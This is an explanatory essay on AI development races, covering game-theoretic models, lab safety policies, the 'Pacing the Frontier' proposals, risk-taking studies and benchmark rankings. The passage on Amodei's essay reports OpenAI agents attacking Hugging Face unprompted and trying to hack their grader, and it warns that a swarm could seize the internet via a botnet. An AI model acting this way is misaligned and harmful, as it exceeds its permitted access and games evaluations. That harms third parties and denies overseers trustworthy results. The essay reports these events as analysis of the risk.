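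Imitation also makes gambling less attractive. In the example with Alder and Birch, a one-in-four chance of winning later was enough to make Birch wait, and a company that can cheaply copy its rival's methods may have better odds. But copying brings the laggard closer, and close laggards have more to gain by cutting tests. Copied methods may also give the laggard a powerful model before it has learned to make one safe.

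A laggard could also compete by being safer than the leader. In Han's model, customers abandon an unsafe developer in any round in which its conduct is discovered, and a safe rival gets the whole market. With a market worth 4 per round and a safety cost of 1, a safe developer earns more per round than an unsafe one if the chance of discovery is above 37.5 per cent, even ignoring the risk of a setback. If the chance is 10 per cent, the safe developer earns 0.84 per round and the unsafe one 2.16. A laggard can therefore compete on safety only if outsiders often catch unsafe developers. Even certain discovery would not make this worthwhile in the model's short race, where the market pays at most 400 over 100 rounds and the winner's prize is 10,000.

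## Leaders with time to spare

A leader can slow down and still stay ahead. If Alder is six months ahead of Birch, it can test its new model for three extra months and still release it three months before Birch has anything as good. A laggard that took the same three months would fall further behind. Some people who worry about the AI race therefore hope that a careful company will lead by enough to use some of that time for safety.

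Alder can use its lead to hold back a finished model or to postpone training a new one. If it holds back a finished model, it loses sales, but its researchers can keep working on the next one and stay ahead in capability. If it postpones training, it also gives up some of its capability lead. Anthropic postponed training in November 2026 but continued its smaller-scale research. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects that research to recover some of the lost time but by no means all of it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

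Extra time helps only if the developer can use it. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models can teach researchers a great deal, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability could greatly reduce the risk.

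### Why a leader might keep its lead

In Armstrong's model, a leader spends its whole lead on precautions, unless it can take every precaution without using it all. It has no reason to save any of the lead, because winning by a day is worth as much as winning by a year. But real companies earn more the longer they stay ahead. If Alder's new model brings in an extra $500 million for each month that nobody can match it, spending three months of the lead on testing costs Alder $1.5 billion.

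Alder may also fear that Birch will catch up. If Alder spends three months of its six-month lead on this year's model, it may start next year's race only three months ahead, and both companies would then have more reason to cut safety.

Alder also does not know exactly how long its lead is. Suppose it thinks Birch is equally likely to be two, six or ten months behind. The average is six months, but if Alder delayed for four months, it would have a one-in-three chance of losing first place. To be certain of staying ahead, it would have to keep the delay under two months.

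A leader may even believe that extending its lead is good for safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that when Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, it attracts recruits, and other companies copy the practice to avoid losing people. He calls this the "Race to the Top" and says it works better for the leading company, though he accepts that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

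Some leaders grow complacent. Because nothing has gone wrong so far and no customer is asking for more tests, they spend the spare months on other things. An agreement with rivals would not fix this.

### When it pays a leader to wait

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* works out when a leader that cares only about profit would let its rival catch up. At every moment, each of two firms chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Whatever they choose, safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, *g*, which is slower than racing. There is a risk of disaster only when the more advanced firm's capability exceeds the level of safety, and that risk grows or stays the same as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

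Development costs nothing in the model. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls as its rival's capability rises. The firm can either pace, advancing at speed *g* along the safety level without risk, or race and accept the danger.

In one of the paper's examples, safety advances at half the top speed. At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profit by 2 per period (of arbitrary length), and its rival's progress lowers it by 1. If a firm slows to half speed while its rival races, its profit growth falls by 1. If both slow down, each firm's growth falls by only 0.5, because its rival's slower progress makes up half the loss.

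The firms compare this loss with the danger of racing. Fudenberg and Koh measure that danger by the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the safety level worth the same as it is under the actual, changing risk. The effective hazard divides the possible outcomes into three regimes.

| Effective hazard | Which behaviour can last | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only | Slowing down costs more than the danger it removes, even if both firms do it |
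| 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing | Slowing down is worthwhile if the rival does the same |
| Above 1 | Pacing only | Slowing down is worthwhile even if the rival races |

The boundaries are (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, where α is the effect of a firm's own progress on its profit and β is the effect of its rival's. If safety advanced at 0.9 of top speed (*g* = 0.9), the boundaries would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because a firm would give up little by slowing to that pace. Faster safety research therefore makes restraint more likely, and so does a greater danger. The size of a shared disaster matters here because a firm can reduce the danger by slowing down, whereas in some of the models of level rivals it made no difference to how fast anyone went.

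A lagging firm races in both the racing and the pacing equilibrium. As in *Racing to Ruin*, its progress adds no danger until it catches up with the leader, and every step raises its profit. If it held back, the leader would also have to slow down alone for longer, and so would be less willing to wait.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the leader's choice with an effective hazard of 0.9, in the middle regime. The leader is exactly at the safety level, with a capability of 0.20, and the follower is at 0.10. If the leader races, the follower never catches up, and the leader's future profits are worth 0.3448 per unit of its current profit rate. If the leader paces, the follower catches up after 0.2 periods, during which the leader earns 0.1504. Profits after that count for only 55 per cent of their value, because the firms in this example care much less about later profits than present ones. If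 both then race, the leader's total is 0.1504 + 0.5488 × 0.3448 = 0.3396, which is less than it would get by racing from the start. If both then pace, profits from that point are worth 0.4 instead, and the leader's total is about 0.370.

The leader's loss from trusting the wrong rival is therefore 1.5 per cent, and its gain from trusting the right one is 7 per cent. With these numbers, it should pace if it thinks there is more than about a 17 per cent chance that the follower will pace too once it catches up. This is encouraging, but it depends on the lead being short, because the leader bears the cost of slowing down alone until the follower catches up. With a lead of more than about 0.29, racing for ever is worth more to the leader than pacing at once, even if the follower is certain to pace eventually. At a lead of 0.10 the leader's profit is 35 per cent higher than the follower's, and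 at 0.29 it is about 2.4 times as high. A leader with a long lead may therefore be less willing to wait for its rival than one with a short lead.

The leader's choice also depends on how far safety has fallen behind. If the leader is somewhat above the safety level, it stops completely until safety or its rival catches up, although it sometimes races a little further first. If it is far above that level, it keeps racing, because its existing technology would remain dangerous throughout a long pause and it would lose years of growth. In this model, companies that put off slowing down may reach a point where neither wants to.

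The model leaves out the choice that matters most for safety effort, which is whether to hire safety researchers or move them to other work. Safety instead advances by itself, at a rate firms cannot change. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a disaster costs the firms only their own profits, and note that firms would find it easier to pace if they cared about the harm to everyone else.

### Why hidden models make restraint harder

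The analysis so far assumes that each firm can see exactly how advanced the other is. In practice, AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that see each other's progress only after a fixed lag. Each firm paces as long as its rival appears to be pacing, and races for ever once it sees that the rival has cheated.

Suppose the risk of disaster is 0.9 per period whenever the leading released model is above the safety level, and the other numbers stay the same. Pacing is then worth 0.4 to each firm. A firm that cheats gets 0.345 if it is found out at once, 0.377 if detection takes a quarter of a period, 0.4 (the same as an honest firm) if it takes about 0.61 of a period, and 0.410 if it takes a full period. Slower detection lets the cheating firm build a bigger lead in secret, which its rival can never close because both firms race at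 the same speed once the cheating is discovered.

Secrecy matters only in the middle regime. When the danger is small enough, firms race even if they can see everything, and when it is large enough, they can pace however long the lag. In between, firms gain by letting outsiders see their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh give the example of an embedded evaluator, an independent expert who works inside the company. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, could play this role.

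### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader could also offer its rival something in return for staying out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary working paper, models two states that compete to develop transformative AI. In each period, a state decides whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery or a failure that harms both states. Ordinary discoveries bring in some income, and one discovery, which nobody can identify in advance, will be transformative.

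Under the deal they study, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. While the deal holds, the leader is sure to win, the laggard gets knowledge without paying for research, and both suffer fewer failures because only the leader is experimenting. If either side breaks the deal, the race resumes for good.

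The deal may be possible only if the gap is neither too small nor too large, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. In their example, a laggard that is one discovery behind refuses the deal because it has a good chance of winning the race. Both sides accept when the gap is two discoveries, but at three or more the leader refuses because it will probably win anyway and would rather keep its knowledge. If losing the race were only a quarter as bad, the laggard would accept at any gap but the leader would never offer the deal, so fear of losing can make a leader more willing to cooperate.

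A large enough gap prevents a race when ordinary discoveries are worth little, because the laggard gives up, but no gap prevents one when they are worth a great deal.

A leader could instead pay the laggard to stop. Suppose Alder pays Birch every year to do no research. Alder's lead keeps growing, and once Birch is too far behind to be a threat, Alder stops paying. Birch can foresee this and would start racing again before it happened. Alder can foresee that too, so the deal may never begin. Sharing knowledge avoids this problem because Birch always stays close enough to resume the race. Payments can still work in some cases where sharing knowledge cannot, such as when discoveries are so rare that the laggard could expect to be paid for a very long time.

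The deal doesn't always require inspections. A laggard could do research in secret, but it would have to pay for the research, and a failure would reveal the secret work. When failures are likely or the final discovery is far off, the laggard does better by keeping to the deal.

Stafford and Trager compare the deal with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which states with nuclear weapons promised to share civilian nuclear technology with states that agreed not to build weapons. About 40 countries could make nuclear weapons, and only nine have them. But the evidence on this bargain is mixed. Some studies find that countries that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons, though one of them also finds that joining the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely.

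A deal like this would be hard to make among today's leading AI companies. They may be too close together for any of them to accept second place, and the American ones could face antitrust suits if they agreed on who should do research. Such a deal seems more plausible between governments, or between a leading company and a distant laggard.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Some developers say in their safety policies what they would do if a rival were less careful. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes the protections the company intends to have in place as its models become more capable. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to pause development if those protections were not ready. In version 3, from February 2026, a pause depends on Anthropic having a "significant lead" over its competitors.

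This is a direct promise to use a lead for safety, but it may seldom apply. If Amodei is right that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, Anthropic could usually say that its lead was too small. Anthropic also estimates the lead itself and has a financial reason to estimate low. The policy still allows it to slow down when its lead is short, as it did in November.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allows the company to relax its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it publicly. It also promises to remain "more protective than the other AI developer". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 said that the company's adoption of its protocols might depend on whether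 other developers adopted similar ones.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, also from February 2025, has a less obvious version of the same idea. Its test is whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. A model that offers no more help than one already available would pass, even if both were dangerous.

The reasoning behind these clauses is sound for some kinds of misuse. If a criminal can already get instructions from Birch's model, Alder prevents little harm by refusing to give them. The reasoning is much weaker for accidents, because Birch's carelessness does not make Alder's system safer. If Alder's and Birch's systems each have an independent 10 per cent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is 19 per cent.

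These clauses mostly restrain a company that is clearly ahead. The first company to build a dangerous capability cannot point to a rival that has already released it, but later ones can. In a close race, a company can more easily argue that its lead is too short or that a rival has already done the damage.

Conditional promises can still be useful. The blog techtrenches.dev calls Anthropic's earlier pledge to slow down only if every rival did the same "a pledge that never has to be kept". But the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model sustain pacing this way, each slowing down only as long as the other does. Such a pledge is weak when nobody can check whether rivals have slowed down, because each company may then reasonably assume that they have not.

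### Pacing the frontier

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, they asked the US government to back international work on the tools that pacing would require.

Amodei published his essay of almost the same name in September and gave two reasons for slowing down. He believed that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being told to, and tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

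Pacing in his sense does not stop companies from training models. They would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators the same kind of access as its employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law requires it.
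3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The other two steps depend on rivals, and Amodei presented coordination as a way to gain time without giving up commercial advantage or America's lead. Fudenberg and Koh's model supports taking the steps in this order, because evaluators shorten the time a company can race undetected, which makes it easier for the others to trust an agreement.

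The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind soon expressed support, and OpenAI agreed to accept evaluators too. But Elon Musk replied only "Dario is right", and Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither he nor Sam Altman of OpenAI endorsed the full plan. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

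In the second part of his essay, published on 30 November, Amodei called for a law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists the requirements he proposed. Companies at or near the frontier would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model and again before releasing it, submit to outside tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. They would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. The authorities could block a model that was not safe enough for its abilities. Anthropic is already trying a voluntary 14-day wait, during which it may still use the new model for safety and security research.

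A legally required wait would affect all American companies alike, so none would lose ground to another, but their lead over foreign rivals could shrink. If a 90-day wait delayed every model generation by 90 days, a lead of six to twelve months over companies that did not wait would disappear in two to four generations. The real loss would probably be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait.

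### Does pacing protect the companies in front?

Critics suspect Amodei wants rules that would keep his company ahead. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that new companies could not afford to comply, leaving the market to a few rich ones. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, fears that incumbents would write the rules and shut out everyone behind them, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

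This objection applies to some of the proposals more than others. Large and small companies alike would have to pay for audits and evaluators, which would burden the small ones more. Most start-ups would be exempt because they are nowhere near the frontier, but they would lose the exemption just as they became a threat to the leaders. The waiting period could instead help laggards. If it applied only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's 14-day trial does, a laggard could continue at full speed until it caught up.

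In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race. In a shorter version, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay his company's stock market listing. Karpf also rejects the comparison between embedded evaluators and the supervisors who work inside banks, because bank supervisors are backed by the threat of serious government penalties. Amodei's November proposals partly address this objection by giving the authorities power to block a model.

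Self-interest is a good reason to examine the details of a proposal, but it doesn't show that the proposal would fail. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle regime, firms want to pace together because it is more profitable than racing. The critics would have a stronger case if the leader lost nothing by pacing, but the evidence on this is unclear. Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Yet its shares rose by about 7 per cent on the day that Amodei's second essay appeared, according to techtrenches.dev, which also notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway.

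Others doubt that anyone could enforce a limit. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* notes that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. Similarly, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The article also objects that Amodei wants the United States to slow down and widen its lead over China at the same time. These aims conflict less than they seem to, since a longer lead would give American companies more room to slow down. But the article cites a race model in which a laggard stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, rather than when it has fewer chips.

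Some safety-minded critics think Amodei asks for too little. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that Anthropic pulls its rivals into a race towards superintelligence while encouraging them to be more careful. That trade-off is bad if even the most careful company is not careful enough. Amodei says the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. Anthropic could therefore give up some of its lead and keep much of its influence over the others.

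## What experiments and field data show about position and risk-taking

The models in the earlier sections predict how a developer would behave if it understood its own interests and acted on them. Nobody can test these predictions directly by putting one AI company ahead of another at random and watching what happens to its safety work, so researchers have studied people in online games and laboratory contests, and collected records of athletes, fund managers and scientists. Only one of these studies uses a game about AI, and its evidence on falling behind is weaker than its title suggests. The best evidence that people gamble when they are behind comes from weightlifting, where the risks have little to do with safety.

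### An AI race for a £2 prize

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online and matched them in pairs, with each person playing a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. They could see each other's past choices and progress. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

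The player with the most steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Players also earned points in each round. If both chose safe, they got 1 point each, and if both chose unsafe, they got 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player got 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. An unsafe move therefore earned 1.4 points more than a safe one, whatever the rival did.

A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. With a 60 per cent maximum, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in three of nine rounds had a 20 per cent chance of a setback.

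These rules strongly reward a narrow lead. Suppose Alder and Birch play nine rounds, the expected length of the game. If both are always safe, each earns 59 points. If Alder makes one unsafe move and Birch makes none, Alder wins by half a step and earns 110.4 points. Even in the 90 per cent group, Alder's chance of a setback is only 10 per cent, so its expected score is about 99 points. Birch could take the lead with two unsafe moves, and Alder could retake it with three.

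The rules also spare losers from the consequences of unsafe play, because only winners and tied players can suffer a setback. A player who is sure to lose should choose the unsafe option in every remaining round and collect the extra 1.4 points. For a player who is sure to win in the 90 per cent group, each unsafe move in a nine-round race adds ten percentage points to the chance of losing everything. Players who understood the rules would therefore tend to be less careful when far behind. Outside the experiment, a lagging developer's model can cause an accident even if the developer never catches up.

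### What the players did

The 338 participants in the main analysis chose the unsafe option 58 per cent of the time. Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses in May 2024, before collecting data. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They also expected a player's general attitude to risk, measured with a separate choice of gambles, to predict unsafe moves.

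The results supported neither hypothesis. After the first round, players chose the unsafe option 56 per cent of the time in both groups, and their choice of gamble did not predict what they did in the race.

Players in the 10 per cent group chose the unsafe option more often, 64 per cent of the time. But the researchers added this group after seeing the earlier results, and 69 per cent of its players were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group. Once the analysis allowed for nationality and other personal characteristics, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

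The findings about position come from exploratory analysis, in which researchers look for patterns they did not predict. These findings are useful for suggesting hypotheses, but anyone who checks enough patterns will find some that are due to chance.

The strongest pattern in the main analysis was imitation. Players were much more likely to choose the unsafe option if their rival had just done so. In one version, a player who otherwise had a 50 per cent chance of choosing it would have about a 70 per cent chance after the rival did. In the type of model that the researchers had registered in advance, which allows for some pairs being less careful than others throughout the race, the effect was smaller and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

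The effect of being ahead depended on what both players had done in the previous round. The table shows how one extra step of lead changes the chance of an unsafe move for a player who would otherwise have an even chance of making one. The two columns come from two versions of the analysis, one of which also accounts for the player's first-round choice.

| Previous round | Chance of an unsafe move, allowing for first choice | Chance without allowing for it |
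|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 43% | 44% |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | 54% | 55% |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | 48% | 49% |
| Both unsafe | 55% | 56% |

Players who were ahead were noticeably safer only when both players had just been safe. This result was barely significant in the first version (a coefficient of −0.296, p = 0.048) and not significant in the second (−0.238, p = 0.113). After a player's own unsafe move, a bigger lead went with slightly less safety. The interaction behind this reversal was significant in both versions (+0.466 in the first). Players were unsafe more than half the time, so both had been safe in only a minority of rounds.

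Averaged over all these situations, players who were ahead were, if anything, a little less careful. When the researchers estimated a single effect of position across all rounds, the coefficient was +0.106 in one version and +0.065 in the other, and neither was significant at the usual level.

### Why falling behind may not be the cause

Both players in a pair play the same number of rounds, so a player can get ahead only by choosing the unsafe option more often. A player who is one step behind has made two fewer unsafe moves than the rival. Position in this game therefore cannot be separated from a player's willingness to take risks. People who readily take risks tend to get ahead and keep taking risks, which may be why the simpler analysis found leaders slightly less careful.

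For the same reason, the rules guarantee that winners choose the unsafe option more often than losers in every race that does not end in a tie, so observing this is not a discovery.

The word "drives" in the title is therefore too strong. The data support only the narrower claim that after a round in which both players played safe, those who were behind were somewhat more likely to switch to unsafe play, though this finding was fragile. Fernández Domingos and Han say that their estimates are associations and do not isolate the effect of one round on the next. They interpret the pattern as a fear of falling behind, but players who were only calculating their earnings could have behaved the same way. A better test would randomly give one player in each pair a head start and let losers suffer setbacks too.

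The accompanying evolutionary model does not settle the matter, because none of its players responds to the size of the gap. They are always safe, always unsafe, or start safe or unsafe and then copy their rival's last move. The model also fitted the data best when higher earnings had very little influence on which strategies spread, which means much of the behaviour it predicted was noise.

The finding about imitation has better support. It fits the worry that if one company cuts safety, its rivals will cut it in response, whichever of them is ahead. But this evidence is also exploratory, and it comes from people playing for a few pounds in a game where their failures could not hurt anyone else.

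### Contests in which luck decides who is behind

Players in the AI race game fell behind by being careful. In a contest that involves luck, careful and bold people can both fall behind, which makes it easier to separate the effect of position from the effect of caution.

Eriksen and Kvaløy (2012), in *Myopic risk-taking in tournaments*, put 120 Norwegian students into groups of three. In each of nine rounds, a student received 100 units of experimental money and decided how much to bet on a lottery. The lottery had a one-in-three chance of paying a profit of two and a half times the stake; otherwise, the student lost the stake. Only the student with the most money in each group after nine rounds won the prize, 600 Norwegian kroner (a little over $100).

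Suppose one student leads another by 50 units before the last round and bets nothing. The student behind is certain to lose if she also bets nothing, but has a one-in-three chance of overtaking if she bets more than 20 units. Losing the bet would not reduce her prize, because second place pays no more than third. Students who were behind did take significantly more risk than those in front, and they took more the further behind they were.

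The contest also changed how students responded to feedback. When students were paid for their own results alone, those who learned their results after every round bet less on average (49 units) than those who learned them every three rounds (59). In the contest, those who learned their results every round bet more (60 versus 55). The published version of the study, *Myopic risk-taking in tournaments* (2014), reports only a tendency to take more risk when feedback is frequent. In a later experiment, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015) designed contests in which the best strategy was to take no risk at all. Students took fewer needless risks when they had fewer opponents and less information about previous winners.

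If AI companies respond similarly, frequent public rankings of their models might encourage them to take more risks. The comparison is limited, though, because the students' stakes were worthless unless they won, while a developer that comes second still has customers and a reputation to protect.

In *Risk-taking tournaments*, Nieken and Sliwka (2010) studied two players who each choose between a safe and a risky strategy, where one may start with a lead. In their theory, the best choice depends on the size of the lead and on whether the two players' risky strategies tend to succeed or fail together. If they do, as when Alder and Birch try the same training method, the leader can protect its lead by copying the laggard's gamble. If they succeed or fail independently, copying protects the lead much less, and playing safe may be better. Laboratory participants mostly behaved as the theory predicted.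 A laggard's gamble could therefore prompt the leader to gamble too, particularly in an industry where companies use similar methods.

### Weightlifters

In weightlifting, researchers can observe how much risk competitors choose before seeing the result, because athletes must announce the weight they will try on each attempt. Athletes have three attempts at each of two lifts, and their best successful attempt at each counts towards the final score. A heavier weight adds more to the score if the lift succeeds but is more likely to end in failure.

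Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, analysed 41,550 weightlifting attempts by 3,763 athletes at the Olympic Games and the world and European championships between 1990 and 2006. An athlete's place changed by more than six positions on average during a competition, so they could compare the same athlete in different places at the same event. The results therefore do not simply reflect stronger athletes choosing heavier weights.

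Athletes took the least risk when they were in first place. They announced steadily heavier weights as their rank dropped from first to about sixth, then lighter weights at lower ranks, and athletes below seventeenth place took no more risk than the leaders. In the simplest comparisons, athletes in sixth place tried 0.65 to 0.89 kilograms more than they would have in first. When the researchers also corrected for the effect of earlier attempts on an athlete's place, the difference was at least 1.8 kilograms, about half the usual increase from one attempt to the next.

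This pattern fits the theory that laggards gamble when they are close enough for a lucky result to matter and stop when they are too far behind. Compared with athletes who had close rivals on both sides, those close behind the next competitor and well ahead of the one below tried to lift about 1.2 kilograms more, while those far behind the next competitor and only just ahead of the one below tried about 1.2 kilograms less. Athletes also took more risk when more than half of the field was within 10 kilograms of them.

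The prizes seem to explain part of the pattern. There was a jump in risk between third place, which brings a medal, and fourth, which does not. The only larger jump between neighbouring places was between first and second. A company's willingness to take risks may likewise depend on what it expects to gain by moving up one place, which may be very different for a company trying to become the market leader and one trying to stay in business.

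The extra risk was small. Each additional kilogram reduced the chance of a successful lift by about 1.2 percentage points, so an athlete in sixth place who added 1.8 kilograms lowered that chance by only about two points. This is a much smaller risk than releasing a model without finishing its safety tests. It is also more like a bold technical bet than a cut to safety, since an athlete who fails loses a chance to score but harms no one else.

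Genakos and Pagliero also found that a weightlifter was at least 10 per cent more likely to lift the same weight when in sixth place than when in first, probably because of the pressure of leading. A leader could therefore take less risk than rivals and still fail. If the same is true of companies, an accident at a leading developer is weak evidence that it took more risks than its rivals.

### Team sports and investment funds

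Evidence from team sports is mixed. *Risk Taking Behavior in Tournaments* (Grund, Höcker and Zimmermann, 2010) measured risk-taking by American professional basketball teams in the 2007/08 season using their share of three-point shots, which are worth more than ordinary shots but harder to make. Teams that were behind took more of them. This was usually a mistake, and improved their chance of winning only when they were far behind.

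Laggards may therefore gamble even when it does not benefit them, so a model of rational companies could underestimate how often a company that is slightly behind will act recklessly. The basketball evidence may not apply fully to companies, though, because a coach has to decide within seconds, while a company can discuss a release for weeks.

By contrast, *Leading Effect, Risk Taking and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments* found no support for the theory's predictions that leading teams would try harder or sabotage their rivals and that trailing teams would take more risks in the final stage. The teams were professionals who started from unequal positions and had clear incentives. Trailing competitors therefore do not take more risks in every contest.

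Investment funds are closer to AI companies in one respect, because their managers take risks with other people's money. Investors move their savings to funds that have outperformed others, and each calendar year serves as a contest between funds. In 1996 Brown, Harlow and Starks reported that mutual funds doing relatively badly at mid-year increased the volatility of their returns in the second half. A manager whose fund is already unattractive loses little if a bet fails, while the fund's investors bear the loss.

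Later researchers have questioned this result. Eriksen and Kvaløy describe the evidence as mixed, citing Koski and Pontiff (1999) and Busse (2001) alongside the original study. Busse used daily returns, which measure volatility more accurately than monthly ones, and did not find that losing funds took more risk. Even if the original result were sound, volatility would be a poor proxy for safety effort, because a fund can become more volatile by buying different shares without its staff doing any less checking.

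### Rushed work in structural biology

Most of these studies measure how boldly people bet rather than how carefully they work. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied something much closer to cutting safety in *Race to the Bottom*, a paper on competition between scientists who determine the three-dimensional structures of proteins. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. A team that spends longer can produce a more accurate structure, but another team is more likely to publish first.

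Hill and Stein used data from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where scientists deposit protein structures with standard measures of quality. They estimated how important each protein would have seemed before anyone had solved its structure. The proteins that seemed most important attracted more competing teams, and scientists solved their structures faster and to a lower standard.

Important proteins might also be harder to study, which would explain the lower quality even if no one rushed. To check this, Hill and Stein looked at scientists in large projects whose main task was to add many structures to the archive, and who therefore had less to gain by publishing first. The link between a protein's promise and poor quality was weaker among them. This makes it more likely that competition caused much of the lower quality, though perhaps not all of it.

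Of the studies here, this one comes closest to the case of a developer that shortens its tests because a rival is about to launch. A poor protein structure also harms other scientists who rely on it or have to redo it, much as a poorly tested model can harm people who had no part in releasing it. But the scientists usually knew only that others might be working on the same protein, not how far the others had got. The study therefore shows that scientists rush their work when a race is crowded, but not whether those ahead, behind or level rushed most.

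## How to tell which AI developer is ahead

The scientists who hurried to publish protein structures usually did not know how far their rivals had got. AI developers know more, because several organisations publish rankings of released models, but these rankings often put different companies first. Developers also keep some models to themselves, and the company with the best model may not have the most customers.

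### Two rankings and two leaders

Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts the results of dozens of tests on one scale. OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, scores 150. Since September 2024 the highest score has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, so a one-point lead equals about 26 days of progress at that rate.

The company Artificial Analysis publishes a rival index. Its current version uses nine tests. Knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for a quarter of the score. The weights can decide who comes first. Suppose Alder's model scores 72 in coding and 56 in the other three categories, while Birch's scores 61 in all four. With equal weights, Birch leads by 61 to 60. If coding counted for 40 per cent and the others for 20 per cent each, Alder would lead by 62.4 to 61.

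The two indexes had different leaders on 7 June 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 led the Artificial Analysis index with 61.4 to 60.2 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026). OpenAI led Epoch's index by about three points, or two and a half months. Much of the difference came from GPT-5.5 Pro, a stronger version of OpenAI's model that Epoch ranked and Artificial Analysis apparently did not. Without it, the two companies were almost level on Epoch's index too.

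Two days later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, and Artificial Analysis (2026) put it nearly five points ahead of any other company's best model. On Epoch's index it was almost level with GPT-5.5 Pro. The news site ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 led by one point, but a later version of Epoch's table has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points, or about a week. The uncertainty range around each score is more than ten points wide, so the index cannot show which model was better.

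Scores from different dates can also mislead. Fable 5 scored 64.9 on the Artificial Analysis index on 9 June, 60 on 17 July and 50 in September. The score fell because Artificial Analysis changed the tests, not because the model became worse. Scores can be compared only within the same version of the index.

### How long a lead lasts

OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place on Epoch's index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest stay, by OpenAI's o1, was a little over three months. After Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the lead changed 17 times by June 2026, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

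These changes are between models, and a company's new model often overtakes its own previous one, so the leading company has changed less often than the leading model. In Epoch's list of record-holders, OpenAI's o1-mini and o1 held the record for more than six months, until Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat them on 31 March 2025. OpenAI's o3 took the record back 16 days later. Anthropic's brief lead in June 2026 was its first since 2024.

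Still, the gaps have become small. In early June 2026 only two companies had a model above 50 on the Artificial Analysis index. By 17 July there were six: Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lead over the next company had shrunk from four points to one. Google was not among the six but was in third place four months later.

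Such short leads leave little time for extra testing. If a developer today tested a new model for six months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, several rivals would probably pass it before the model came out.

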